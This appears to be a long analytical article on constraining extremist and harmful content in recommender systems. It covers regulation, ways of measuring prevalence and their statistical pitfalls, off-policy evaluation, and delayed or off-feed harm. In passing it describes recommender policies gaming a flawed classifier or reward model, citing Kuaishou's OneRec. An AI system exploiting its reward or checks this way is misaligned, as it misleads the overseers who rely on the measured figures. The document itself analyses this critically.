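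The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. Every year they must assess the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal content and damage to elections or fundamental rights, and reduce those risks, for instance by changing the recommender. Freedom of expression is one of the rights they must consider, so removing too much content is also a risk under the Act. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid blue ticks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not what its recommender shows.

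Britain's Online Safety Act makes terrorism a priority category of illegal content. Platforms have to assess how likely users are to encounter such content, taking their algorithms into account, and use proportionate measures against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In its codes, Ofcom asks some platforms that test recommender changes on real users to record safety measurements during the test. These measurements are close to a cost in constrained reinforcement learning, but the codes don't set a maximum level. Brancatisano reported for Channel 4 News in December 2026 that the government is also raising the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 and will switch off personalised recommendations by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

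Australia's Digital Duty of Care passed on 25 November 2026 and takes effect in a year. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. Platforms must assess their risks every year, and Australians will be able to sue them for breaches.

The September draft required platforms to provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the available remedies, their cost and their effect on privacy. This test is more like a penalty than a constraint, because a platform may leave a risk in place if removing it would be grossly disproportionate. But the draft also let the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, specify "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for risk assessments and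 the reports that platforms must submit. The Commissioner could presumably ask how many recommendations in every 10,000 were terrorist material and set a benchmark for that number. Missing the benchmark would be evidence against a platform but not automatically a breach.

The draft did contain one limit, a ban on personalised recommendation for under-16s on social media, which it classed as a feature with "negative behavioural impacts". A rule like this does not need a definition of extremism, because it applies to all content, including football clips and cookery.

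Opponents attacked the law mainly for its vagueness. According to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship". In Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, the opposition's communications spokesperson objected to "undefined concepts of harm". Industry groups warned that platforms would remove too much content in order to avoid fines. The Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigned for the law, welcomed the same fines as an incentive for platforms to clean up.

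An analysis from the Sydney university UTS (2026) instead criticized the draft as too narrow, noting that comparable laws, such as the EU's, cover risks to democracy and free expression.

Publishing a number would partly answer the objection about vagueness, since companies would know what they had to achieve. But a minister would also have to say how much terrorist content is acceptable, which may be why the laws are written in terms of risk and proportion instead.

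### Letting other people decide

Users could make some of these choices themselves. Australia's law requires platforms to ask people whether their default feed should contain recommendations or only posts from accounts they follow. Chanel Contos, whose group Teach Us Consent campaigned for this requirement and now wants Britain to copy it, told Brancatisano that it is not censorship because people who love their algorithm can keep it.

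This answers the free-expression objection well but is a weak remedy for extremism, because the people most exposed to extremist content are probably among those who love their algorithm. A following-only feed also does nothing for someone who already follows extremists, and Moehring and colleagues point out that chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly. Finer controls have problems too. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice large effects from controls that worked.

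Stray and colleagues would rather involve everyone affected, including people who make content and people who never use the platform. The methods they list are surveys, interviews, participatory design and deliberation, in which a group learns about a problem and discusses it before giving its view. They used a small version of this process to refine their own list of values. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, chose a type of recommender, rated how much each value mattered for it, and then discussed the values in small groups.

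Forty people with a professional interest in recommenders cannot speak for the public, and the exercise was not meant to produce universal values. It also did not come close to setting a limit. A panel of ordinary users could go further if it were asked concrete questions, such as whether it is worse for 95,000 people to see one or two extremist videos each or for 5,000 people to see 20 each. Its answer would help a company choose between a limit on average exposure and one that protects the most exposed users, though the panel would still depend on the company for the facts.

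Stray and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good, because software has to optimise something. A news recommender that never shows false stories still needs a criterion for choosing among true ones. Under a constraint on extremist content, a recommender would still use engagement to choose among the items the constraint permits.

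Moehring and colleagues, a working group of academics and former industry staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, mainly want platforms to publish the data and weights behind their recommendations, along with the measures they use to judge their product teams. The group says platforms reward those teams for short-term growth in usage. That would also give the teams a reason to prefer a loose definition of extremism and a high limit.

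They also call for *holdout experiments*, in which a platform exempts some users from changes to its design for at least 12 months, publishes the combined results and lets an independent auditor check them. A randomly assigned holdout group would be a better baseline than people who choose their own feed. Such an experiment compares the new design with the old one, so it could support a rule that no change may increase exposure to extremist content, but it could not show whether the old level of exposure was acceptable.

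Only their guidance for countries outside the United States includes a request for platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results. They wrote their core guidance for American law, where the First Amendment protects most extremist speech from government restriction. Legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and many of those faced court challenges. An American regulator that set a limit on lawful extremist videos would probably face one too, so companies will probably continue to choose $d$ in the United States.

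## Measuring exposure and compliance

Suppose a company has defined extremist content and set a limit of 0.1% of exposures. People can't review everything that users see, so to check whether its recommender meets the limit, the company has to rely on a classifier, human labels for a sample, or both.

### Mostly false alarms

In a hypothetical set of a million exposures, 1,000 (0.1%) are extremist. A classifier catches 90% of the extremist items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

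| | Extremist | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. If the company simply counted flags, it would report a prevalence of 1.09% and conclude that it was far over a limit it had met.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label data. Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence, $r$ the share of extremist items the classifier catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of exposures it flags is

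$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives $(0.01089 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01) = 0.001$, the true prevalence. But the company has to estimate $f$. If it assumed a false positive rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected prevalence would be $0.00189/0.891$, or about 0.21%, about twice the true value. If it assumed 1.1%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero.

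To estimate the prevalence to within a tenth, the company would need to know $f$ to within about 0.009 percentage points, which would require people to check roughly 4.8 million harmless exposures.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this problem. They point out that for rare violations, false positives matter much more than misses. A classifier that misses a tenth of extremist items lowers the measured figure by at most a tenth, while false positives can make it several times too high. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false positive rate is 92% of the measured prevalence.

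Weak classifiers also make the denominator, $r - f$, small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. If a classifier caught 30% of extremist posts in some language and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, the formula would magnify any error in the flagged share fivefold.

No formula helps if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, reports a batch in which the checker flagged nothing, and that checker caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns. A recorded rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a company has met a limit of zero.

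### Labelling a sample

The company could instead ask people to label a random sample. To estimate prevalence to within $h$ with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{h^2}$$

exposures. Measuring a prevalence of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 of them, all correctly labelled.

One academic project has worked on this scale. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, creating the largest hand-labelled dataset in the field. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. They estimated that people posted 225,000 hateful tweets in those languages that day, with a 95% interval of 202,000 to 250,000, or about a tenth either way. Violent hate was much rarer, so their estimate of 11,000 tweets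 was less precise, with an interval of about 7,700 to 15,200, or about a third either way.

A company needs fewer labels if it uses the classifier to choose what people review. In the example, labeling about 15,000 flagged exposures and 49,000 unflagged ones, then weighting each group by its share of all exposures, would give the same precision as 384,000 random labels. Most of the labels go to unflagged exposures because the 100 items the classifier missed are scattered among almost a million others. At Pinterest, sampling by risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

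Measuring prevalence accurately requires very accurate labels. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, and reviewers catch 90% of extremist items but wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000, they will measure a prevalence of 0.19%. Meta may have two people review an item, with a third to break ties. If each reviewer wrongly marked 1% of harmless items, independently of the others, together they would wrongly mark only 0.03%. But a sarcastic post is likely to mislead several reviewers at once, and Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed only moderately about borderline cases.

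Showing that exposure is far below the limit is easier. If 7,500 random exposures include no extremist item, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.04%. But, as in the two-video app, training tends to push exposure up to the limit. Even with 384,000 labels, a company can't distinguish 0.095% from 0.105%, so if it had to prove it met a limit of 0.1%, it would need to aim for about 0.09% or less.

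Limits that protect the most exposed users are even harder to check. If each user gets 100 recommendations a week and the false positive rate is 1%, the average user gets one false flag a week. Random errors alone would give the 1% of users with the most flags an average of about 4.4, more than twice the limit of 2 in the earlier CVaR example. A reliable check would require labelling everything each sampled user saw. Dobi and colleagues leave even a simpler measure, the share of users who saw any violating item, to future work.

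### Classifiers on real posts

The example's classifier is better than those Tonneau and colleagues tested on their tweets. None of those could catch most hate at any threshold without flagging a great deal of harmless material. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, caught a large share of the hate only at very low precision, meaning most of its flags were wrong.

The specialised classifiers were better at ranking. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. If a million tweets contained 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450, or one in every 22 they read. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group, while others quoted hate speech to discuss it.

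A ranking like this may be enough to reduce exposure. In one simulation, reviewers read the tweets with the highest combined scores for hate and early engagement. Avoiding 80% of engagement with English-language hate this way would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. So a company might be able to cut exposure substantially even if it can't show exactly how much remains.

Error rates also depend on language. Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers did particularly badly outside European languages. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested systems based on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Meta's Llama, and found that both tended to flag too much content in Greek. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, DeepSeek's accuracy on different kinds of Indonesian test case ranged from 7% to 100%. SeaLLM, a model built for the region, ranged from 20% to 99% and did badly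 on some of the cases that DeepSeek handled well. If a company uses error rates measured in English to correct its worldwide figure, the correction could be wrong for most other languages.

Coded language is less well studied. *IYKYK* (2025) describes itself as the first in-depth study of whether language models can identify and decode extremists' in-group language. It cites earlier work in which a model did better on 300 antisemitic "dogwhistles" (phrases with a hidden meaning for insiders) when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle was. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese in online reviews, a harmless version of the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model was the most precise.

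None of these studies tests AI-generated video, such as the clip of an artificial rabbi that topped Instagram's search results, and the tweets Tonneau and colleagues studied predate ChatGPT. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may well be more accurate, but they cannot remove the part of the problem caused by people disagreeing about the right answer.

### Training against a flawed classifier

Measurement errors become more serious when the classifier also supplies the cost during training, because the policy then favours extremist videos that the classifier misses, as the example of the fans showed. This could also affect other users, for example if the two-video app added a coded extremist video that the classifier misses and that earns 5 minutes, one more than the mainstream video.

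If recorded exposure is limited to 0.1%, the best policy shows the coded video 99.9% of the time and the open one 0.1% of the time. It averages 5.001 minutes per recommendation, and its recorded exposure is exactly 0.1%, although every video it shows is extremist.

The recommender can find videos with coded extremist messages even if it can't interpret the messages. If fans recognise a meme and watch the video to the end, their watch time separates it from harmless videos that the classifier scores similarly. Kuaishou's OneRec exploited its reward model in much the same way.

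Real training would be less extreme, but it could still invalidate the correction formula. Suppose a million exposures initially include 900 extremist items that the classifier catches and 100 that it misses. Training cuts the caught items to 90 but raises the missed items to 400. Leaving false positives aside, a company that still believed the classifier caught 90% would estimate that 100 extremist exposures remained, when the true number was 490. It would report a 90% fall when exposure had fallen by 51%, because the classifier now catches only 18% of the extremist items that users see.

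False positives distort training in another way. With the classifier from the first example, recorded exposure starts at 1.09%, so the policy has to cut flagged exposures by about nine-tenths to bring recorded exposure down to a limit of 0.1%. Most flagged exposures are harmless, and the policy will tend to keep the flagged items that people watch longest, which may be the extremist ones.

A better classifier would reduce these problems, as would regularly retraining it on items the new policy recommends. The company also needs a check that does not share the classifier's mistakes. Pinterest keeps its measurement separate from the models that enforce its rules. Those models help choose the sample, but a different language model labels it, and people check some of the labels. The items people check come from the same random draw, so the error rates reflect what users currently see. If Pinterest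 trained its recommender on the language model's labels, the policy could learn to exploit that model instead.

### Estimating exposure before launch

*Off-policy evaluation* uses logs made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A company can use it to estimate whether a new policy would recommend too much extremist content before deploying it.

Exposure is easier to estimate than engagement for a single recommendation. Engineers can run the new policy on logged user records and look up the labels of the videos it picks, without knowing how users would respond. This does not work over a whole session, because the next recommendation depends on how the user responded to the last one, and the logs contain responses only to the old policy's choices.

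Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe the usual solution, *importance weighting*, which reweights whole sessions much as YouTube's engineers reweighted single choices. They use it to estimate rewards, but the same formula works for costs:

$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} c_{i,t}\prod_{j \le t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,j}\mid s_{i,j})}{\pi_0(a_{i,j}\mid s_{i,j})}.$$

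Here $n$ is the number of logged sessions, $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $c_{i,t}$ is 1 if item $t$ in session $i$ was extremist. The product is the weight, which measures how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to make the same choices up to that point, given the same responses from the user.

The weights multiply at each step, so they can become enormous. If the new policy is only 10% more likely to make each of 100 choices, the session's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000.

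Rare costs make this worse. Suppose extremist recommendations happen only at the end of a particular chain of three videos. The old policy picked each video with probability 1%, so one session in a million followed the chain. The new policy picks each with probability 10%, so one in 1,000 will. A log of a million sessions should contain about one such case, with a weight of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, which would make the estimated cost zero and the new policy look safe. If the log contains two, the estimate is twice the true value. To get within a tenth of the true value, the company would need about 384 million sessions.

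Theocharous and colleagues use three methods to put a confidence bound on such estimates. One requires no assumptions about the shape of the data but gives very cautious bounds. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method, the bootstrap, give tighter bounds, but these can fail more often than their stated error rate.

All three bounds were designed to set a lower limit on the reward a new policy earns. If the log lacks a few heavily weighted successes, the estimate is too low, which only makes the company too cautious. With costs, the company needs an upper limit on harm, and the policy looks safer than it is if the log lacks the heavily weighted failures.

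With a simulator, engineers can start simulated users partway along a suspicious chain to see where the new policy leads. But the simulator learns from the same logs, which contain about one example of that chain, so it is more useful for finding dangerous sequences for people to examine than for showing that exposure is below 0.1%.

In the end, the company has to test the recommendation policy on a small group of users and label the items they see. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three content policy areas and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%.

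### What platforms publish

Meta, YouTube and Snap publish estimates of how often people see content that breaks their rules. Meta calls its measure *prevalence*, while YouTube and Snap call theirs *violative view rate*.

Meta reports prevalence by type of violation. Violent and graphic content, for example, accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For rarer violations, reviewers often find too few cases for Meta to give more than an upper limit. In explaining its method, Meta uses the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, or 4 views in every 10,000. The true rate could then be 0.03% or 0.003%. The figures leave out private messages, and Meta doesn't sample every part of its platforms for every type of violation.

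YouTube publishes a single violative view rate for all its rules except those on spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) puts it at 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. YouTube sorts videos into five groups by risk and has people review thousands of views a day, including a larger share of the views from riskier groups. In Barnett's example of 4,000 reviewed views a day and a true rate of 0.2%, the margin for a single day is about 0.1 percentage points. The published margin is smaller because YouTube averages the rate over a whole quarter.

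The rate would not show whether YouTube met a limit on extremist recommendations, because it doesn't separate extremism from other violations, or recommended videos from ones people searched for. It also leaves out borderline videos and recommendations that people ignore.

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) does give a separate figure for terrorism and violent extremism, which accounted for 0.00003% of views, or three in every 10 million, in the second half of 2025. Snap gives no margin of error, and measuring a rate that low to within a tenth of its value from a random sample would take about 1.3 billion labelled views. The report describes the overall rate as covering content "found to violate" Snap's guidelines. If that means only content that Snap's systems and reviewers caught, the figure leaves out the violations they missed.

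User reports are no substitute for measuring exposure. Snap received about 303,000 reports of terrorism or violent extremism in those six months and acted on 1,981 of them, or 0.7%. Most of its action in this category came from automated tools. After Snap introduced a new detection tool, its automated tools found more than twice as many cases as in the previous half-year, but the amount of extremist content may not have doubled.

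Published rates can also change when what users see does not. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes an earlier apparent rise that also came from changes in measurement. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. Meta has said it will start using AI to measure prevalence, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones unless it runs both methods together for a period.

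### What outsiders can check

Outside experts have reviewed some of these methods. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Google paid for the review, judged YouTube's sampling statistically sound, but had no access to its underlying data or code and did not evaluate the quality of its reviewers' decisions. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an accountant's opinion that Meta had fairly stated its figures for late 2021 according to its own criteria. Neither Barnett nor the accountant independently relabelled a sample of what users saw, which is necessary to find errors in the labels.

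Without that, disputes are hard to settle. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that abuse and threats against American politicians rose sharply after Meta relaxed its rules. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both claims could be true, as with the tests of Instagram, because comments aimed at politicians are a tiny share of all views.

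In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) argue that outside methods cannot properly test whether a recommender *causes* people to move towards harmful content. Companies can test this because they routinely give different groups of users different versions of a recommender and compare the results. Knott and colleagues propose that companies add measures of users' relationship with terrorist and violent extremist content to these experiments. Governments would learn the effects without seeing the companies' code or anyone's personal data. New Zealand's government had invited one company to take part.

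Methods for studying recommender systems from outside the company have improved. In a 2023 experiment on X, researchers randomly assigned people to feeds without the company's help, but they could compare only the two feeds X already offered. Researchers inside a company could change one part of the recommender at a time and include far more people.

Experiments of this kind also largely avoid the problem of false positives. Suppose one version of a recommender has a true prevalence of 0.1% and another 0.2%. The classifier from the first example flags 1.089% of exposures under one and 1.178% under the other. Subtracting the two cancels the false positive rate in the numerator:

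$$\theta_2 - \theta_1 = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{r - f} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001.$$

If the company wrongly assumes that $f$ is 0.9%, the answer barely changes. Measuring whether a new version increases exposure is therefore much more reliable than measuring the level of exposure. This requires the classifier to have the same error rates for both versions, which it probably won't if engineers trained only one version against the classifier.

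Under the proposal, the company would still run the experiment and supply the labels, so a government would need some way to check them. Knott and colleagues chose terrorist content partly because companies already share a database of it. If the experiments relied on that database, they would mostly measure known material and miss anything new or coded.

### Exposure and radicalisation

Even a perfect count of exposures would not show how many people changed their views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, and acknowledged that the impact of each view was much harder to gauge. Meta's prevalence figures are based on the assumption that impact is proportional to views, so the hundredth extremist video a person sees counts the same as the first, and a view by a committed extremist counts the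 same as one by a curious teenager.

Surveys can detect shifts in opinion, as they did in the experiment on X, but radicalisation is much rarer. Suppose one person in 100,000 joins a violent group in a given year, and a recommender doubles that risk. An experiment would need about 2.4 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need a way to find out who had joined a violent group. Watch time and changes in what someone clicks on would not be enough to show this, because a person who starts watching extremist videos may be a researcher, a worried parent or a new recruit.

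## Harm that comes late or outside the feed

The constraint described so far records a cost when an app shows someone an extremist item. A company could measure that cost perfectly and still miss harm that builds up over months or happens on another website.

British law recognises some of this harm where children are concerned. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) explains that harm under the Online Safety Act can be *cumulative*, when a child meets harmful content repeatedly or in harmful combinations. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) gives the example of Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after seeing self-harm content on Instagram over a long period. A weekly limit doesn't count exposure from earlier weeks. Harm under the Act can also be *indirect*, when a child sees harmful content and then behaves worse towards others. With extremist content, the indirect harm may be the worst,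 because the victims of an attack may never have used the app.

### A recommender that never shows harmful items

Chee and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, study harm that happens entirely outside the feed. The platform they model never recommends harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find them elsewhere.

In the model, each item $v$ has a score $s_v$ for how much the user likes it. If the scores of the recommended items add up to $s_E$, the probability of a click is

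$$p_{\text{click}} = \frac{s_E}{s_E + c},$$

where a higher value of the constant $c$ makes users more likely to reject the recommendations. Users who reject them choose from everything that exists, in proportion to the scores. The probability of a harmful choice is therefore

$$p_{\text{harm}} = (1 - p_{\text{click}})\,\frac{s_H}{s_\Omega},$$

where $s_H$ is the total score of all harmful items and $s_\Omega$ is the total score of all items.

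Suppose there are only three items. A documentary about wartime battles scores 6, a cooking programme scores 3, and an extremist video on another site scores 1. If $c$ is 2 and the app recommends the documentary, the user clicks 75% of the time and chooses the extremist video 2.5% of the time. If it recommends the cooking programme, the figures are 60% and 4%, so recommending the documentary leads to both more clicks and less extremist viewing.

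Chee and colleagues' first theorem generalises this result. If users' preferences are fixed, recommending the $k$ highest-scoring items maximises $p_{\text{click}} - \lambda p_{\text{harm}}$ for any penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, because the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks.

The result changes if recommendations affect what people like. Chee and colleagues describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers, $u$, and assume that each item the user chooses pulls those tastes towards itself:

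$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_0 + \alpha v_t + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,u_t.$$

Here $u_0$ represents the user's original tastes and $v_t$ describes the chosen item. Items similar to recent choices then get higher scores. Over time, the average user's tastes settle at a point that depends on the recommendation policy, and clicks and harm are measured there.

The war documentaries might now be the worse choice. Suppose that after months of watching them, people click on 80% of recommendations, but 40% of what they choose elsewhere is extremist. After months of cooking programmes, they click on 79%, and only 2% of what they choose elsewhere is extremist. The probability of harm is 8% with the documentaries and 0.4% with the cooking programmes, so any penalty above about 0.13 favours cooking. A constraint that limits the probability of harm to 1% would also rule out the documentaries.

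### Why updating the user's profile is not enough

An obvious way to allow for changing tastes is *alternating optimisation*. The algorithm finds the best policy for the user's current tastes, calculates where those tastes would settle under that policy, and repeats both steps until neither the policy nor the tastes change.

Chee and colleagues prove that this can fail badly. Each time the algorithm chooses a policy, it treats the user's tastes as fixed, so the first theorem applies and the penalty has no effect. Their counterexample has one harmful item and two harmless ones, the first similar to the harmful item and the second nearly its opposite. The user likes the first harmless item slightly more than the second, so the algorithm recommends it. This moves the user's tastes towards both that item and the harmful one, which makes the first item look even better in the next round. The algorithm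 stops there, and about half of the user's choices outside the feed are harmful. Almost none would have been if it had recommended the second item.

By the theorem, the solution can be "arbitrarily suboptimal" because the gap between the two solutions can be made as large as desired by raising $\lambda$, the weight on harm. This is less severe than it sounds, since the probability of harm can never exceed 1.

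The failure is still relevant to real platforms, because a company that regularly updates its estimates of users' tastes and ranks items by them is doing something similar, even if its data are always fresh.

Chee and colleagues' alternative calculates how a small change in the policy would alter clicks and harm, both directly and by moving the point where tastes settle. There is no formula for that point, so the algorithm finds it by repeated calculation and uses the implicit function theorem to work out how the point would move. They prove that tastes settle at a single point if the numbers describing the items are small enough. Their own counterexample does not meet this condition, though tastes can still settle without it.

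They tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of real film ratings, but simulated the changes in taste. For each of five genres, they took the 100 most-rated films and 100 users. They treated a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. Each policy recommended one film at a time, and $\lambda$ was 100. The table shows the results for two genres.

| Policy | Clicks, sci-fi | Harm, sci-fi | Clicks, fantasy | Harm, fantasy |
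|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chee and colleagues' method | 81.2% | 3.7% | 64.9% | 3.4% |
| Alternating optimisation | 74.2% | 5.5% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| Best policy for original tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Random films | 38.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The paper reports that its method improves a combined score for clicks and harm by up to 77% over the alternatives. The 77% figure is for science fiction, compared with random recommendations. Compared with the best alternative, the improvement was 37% for science fiction and only 0.2% for fantasy.

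The simulation also gives recommendations a lot of influence. With the values Chee and colleagues used, a harmless film accounts for half of a user's tastes one step after the user chooses it. If each step is a single film, this is far too much. The experiment shows that a recommender can reduce harm elsewhere if it has an accurate model of how tastes change, but it provides no evidence that real tastes change this way.

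The method reduces harm by steering users toward films that they will come to like and that differ from the harmful ones, which takes the same ability as user tampering. A company might therefore want to limit how far its safety system changes people. When nobody can observe preferences directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests measuring this change by comparing the choices people would make in the same fixed situation under two policies. For example, a platform could occasionally offer the same list of ten films to users of each policy's feed and compare what they choose.

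Ignoring how users respond can cause similar problems for fairness. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports that measures can look fair in the short term but fail to reduce disparities over time, or even widen them.

### When the penalty fades before the content returns

Penalties can also fail because harm takes time to appear. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* considers content that attracts engagement immediately but later drives users away, damages the platform's reputation or leads to fines. It uses the term *replay* for the renewed spread of such content after the penalty for its harm fades.

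In the two-video app, a penalty might start at 8 and halve every week that no harm appears. It would fall to 1 by the third week, and the app would recommend the extremist video again. A Lagrange multiplier can shrink in a similar way while the recorded cost is below a positive limit.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a limit on total cost can take delayed harm into account. But the total has to cover the period in which the harm appears. If the app adds up costs over a week, harm that appears two months later is never counted against the policy that caused it.

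*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* tests for replay in three phases:

1. **Exposure.** A piece of content enters a simulated network and spreads for 500 steps.
2. **Decay.** The content is absent for 200 steps.
3. **Replay.** The test restores the visible starting conditions, erases the policy's memory and introduces the same content for another 500 steps.

The policy learns nothing during the test. The main score, *re-amplification gain*, is the content's peak reach during replay divided by its peak reach during exposure. A score of 1 means the content spread just as far the second time.

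The paper then proves a "no-go" theorem that the expected spread is the same in both phases if the platform always responds in the same way to a given action in a given visible state. Both phases start in the same state, so the policy has the same chance of taking each first action. The chances of each next state are therefore the same, and the same holds for every later step.

The theorem follows almost directly from the design of the test, since nothing makes a frozen policy with no memory behave differently the second time. It does not show that constrained training fails to suppress extremist content, because the score only compares a video's reach in the second phase with its reach in the first. A policy that lets a video reach only 10 people in each phase scores 1, while one that lets it reach 10,000 people and then 3,300 scores 0.33, which looks much better even though far more people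 saw the video. The theorem does establish that content will spread less the second time only if something keeps a record of the harm it did the first time.

The paper's remedy is for the platform to keep that record, separately from the policy. Each region of the network, such as a community of users, has a *trace* $G$ that rises when harm appears and then fades. It also has a *scar* $H$ that grows while the trace is above a threshold and never fades. The platform multiplies the chance of content moving into a region by

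$$\exp(-w_G G - w_H H)$$

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The experiments set $w_H$ to 2. Suppose content has a 40% chance of moving into a region with a scar of 1 and no trace, and would otherwise go somewhere with neither. The multiplier is 0.135, which cuts the chance to about 8%.

In the simulations, content spread through networks of 50 to 1,000 users. Between 15% and 25% of them formed a sensitive group, and a harm signal arrived 50 steps after content reached that group. The table shows results for networks of 250 users. "Return" is the task reward during replay, relative to a policy trained on reward alone.

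| Method | Re-amplification gain | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 | 100% |
| Policy sees traces and scars, which do not affect spread | 0.98 | 96% |
| Platform blocks actions it predicts will cause harm | 0.78 | 82% |
| Traces and scars reduce spread | 0.33 | 82% |
| Same, but switched off during replay | 0.91 | 82% |

The last row is good evidence that the change in how content spreads caused the improvement, since the trained policy was the same.

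The comparison in the second row is less fair because the policy could only choose whether to spread content aggressively, moderately or conservatively. Even when it could see which communities had been harmed, it could not avoid a particular one. A real recommender picks particular items for particular people, so it could use the same record to keep a video away from a sensitive group. The experiment supports keeping a lasting record of harm, but does not show that the record has to be kept outside the policy.

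A real platform would also struggle to identify what harmed a user, because it lacks the simulation's fixed delay and known sensitive group. Someone who gets 100 recommendations a week and shows signs of harm after six months has received about 2,600, and any of them, or none, might be responsible.

The paper acknowledges that scars can make errors in the harm signal last and that platforms could use them for censorship. If opponents of a refugee group falsely reported its posts about a war, for example, the group could permanently lose much of its reach. A version with slowly fading scars scored 0.38, almost as good as the 0.33 with permanent scars, so permanence added little in this test.

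### Penalties that depend on the user

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid that penalises risky films more heavily when a user is at risk of suicide. It adjusts the scores from an existing recommender:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; \text{rel} - \alpha v \rho + \beta v \tau\right).$$

Here $\text{rel}$ is the predicted interest in the film, $v$ is the user's vulnerability, $\rho$ is the film's risk and $\tau$ is its therapeutic value. All four range from 0 to 1, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2 in the main experiment.

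*Copycat*, a thriller, has a risk of 0.7 and a therapeutic value of 0.3, while *Toy Story* has 0.05 and 0.85. If the predicted interest is 0.8 for *Copycat* and 0.6 for *Toy Story*, those are also the final scores for a user with no vulnerability. For a user in extreme crisis, *Copycat* drops to 0.72 and *Toy Story* rises to 0.76, so *Toy Story* ranks first.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues had a language model play the role of a psychologist and rate films from their synopses. They then simulated a crisis by raising every user's vulnerability from 0 to 1. The share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, reaching zero at a vulnerability of 0.56. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though they call this loss slight.

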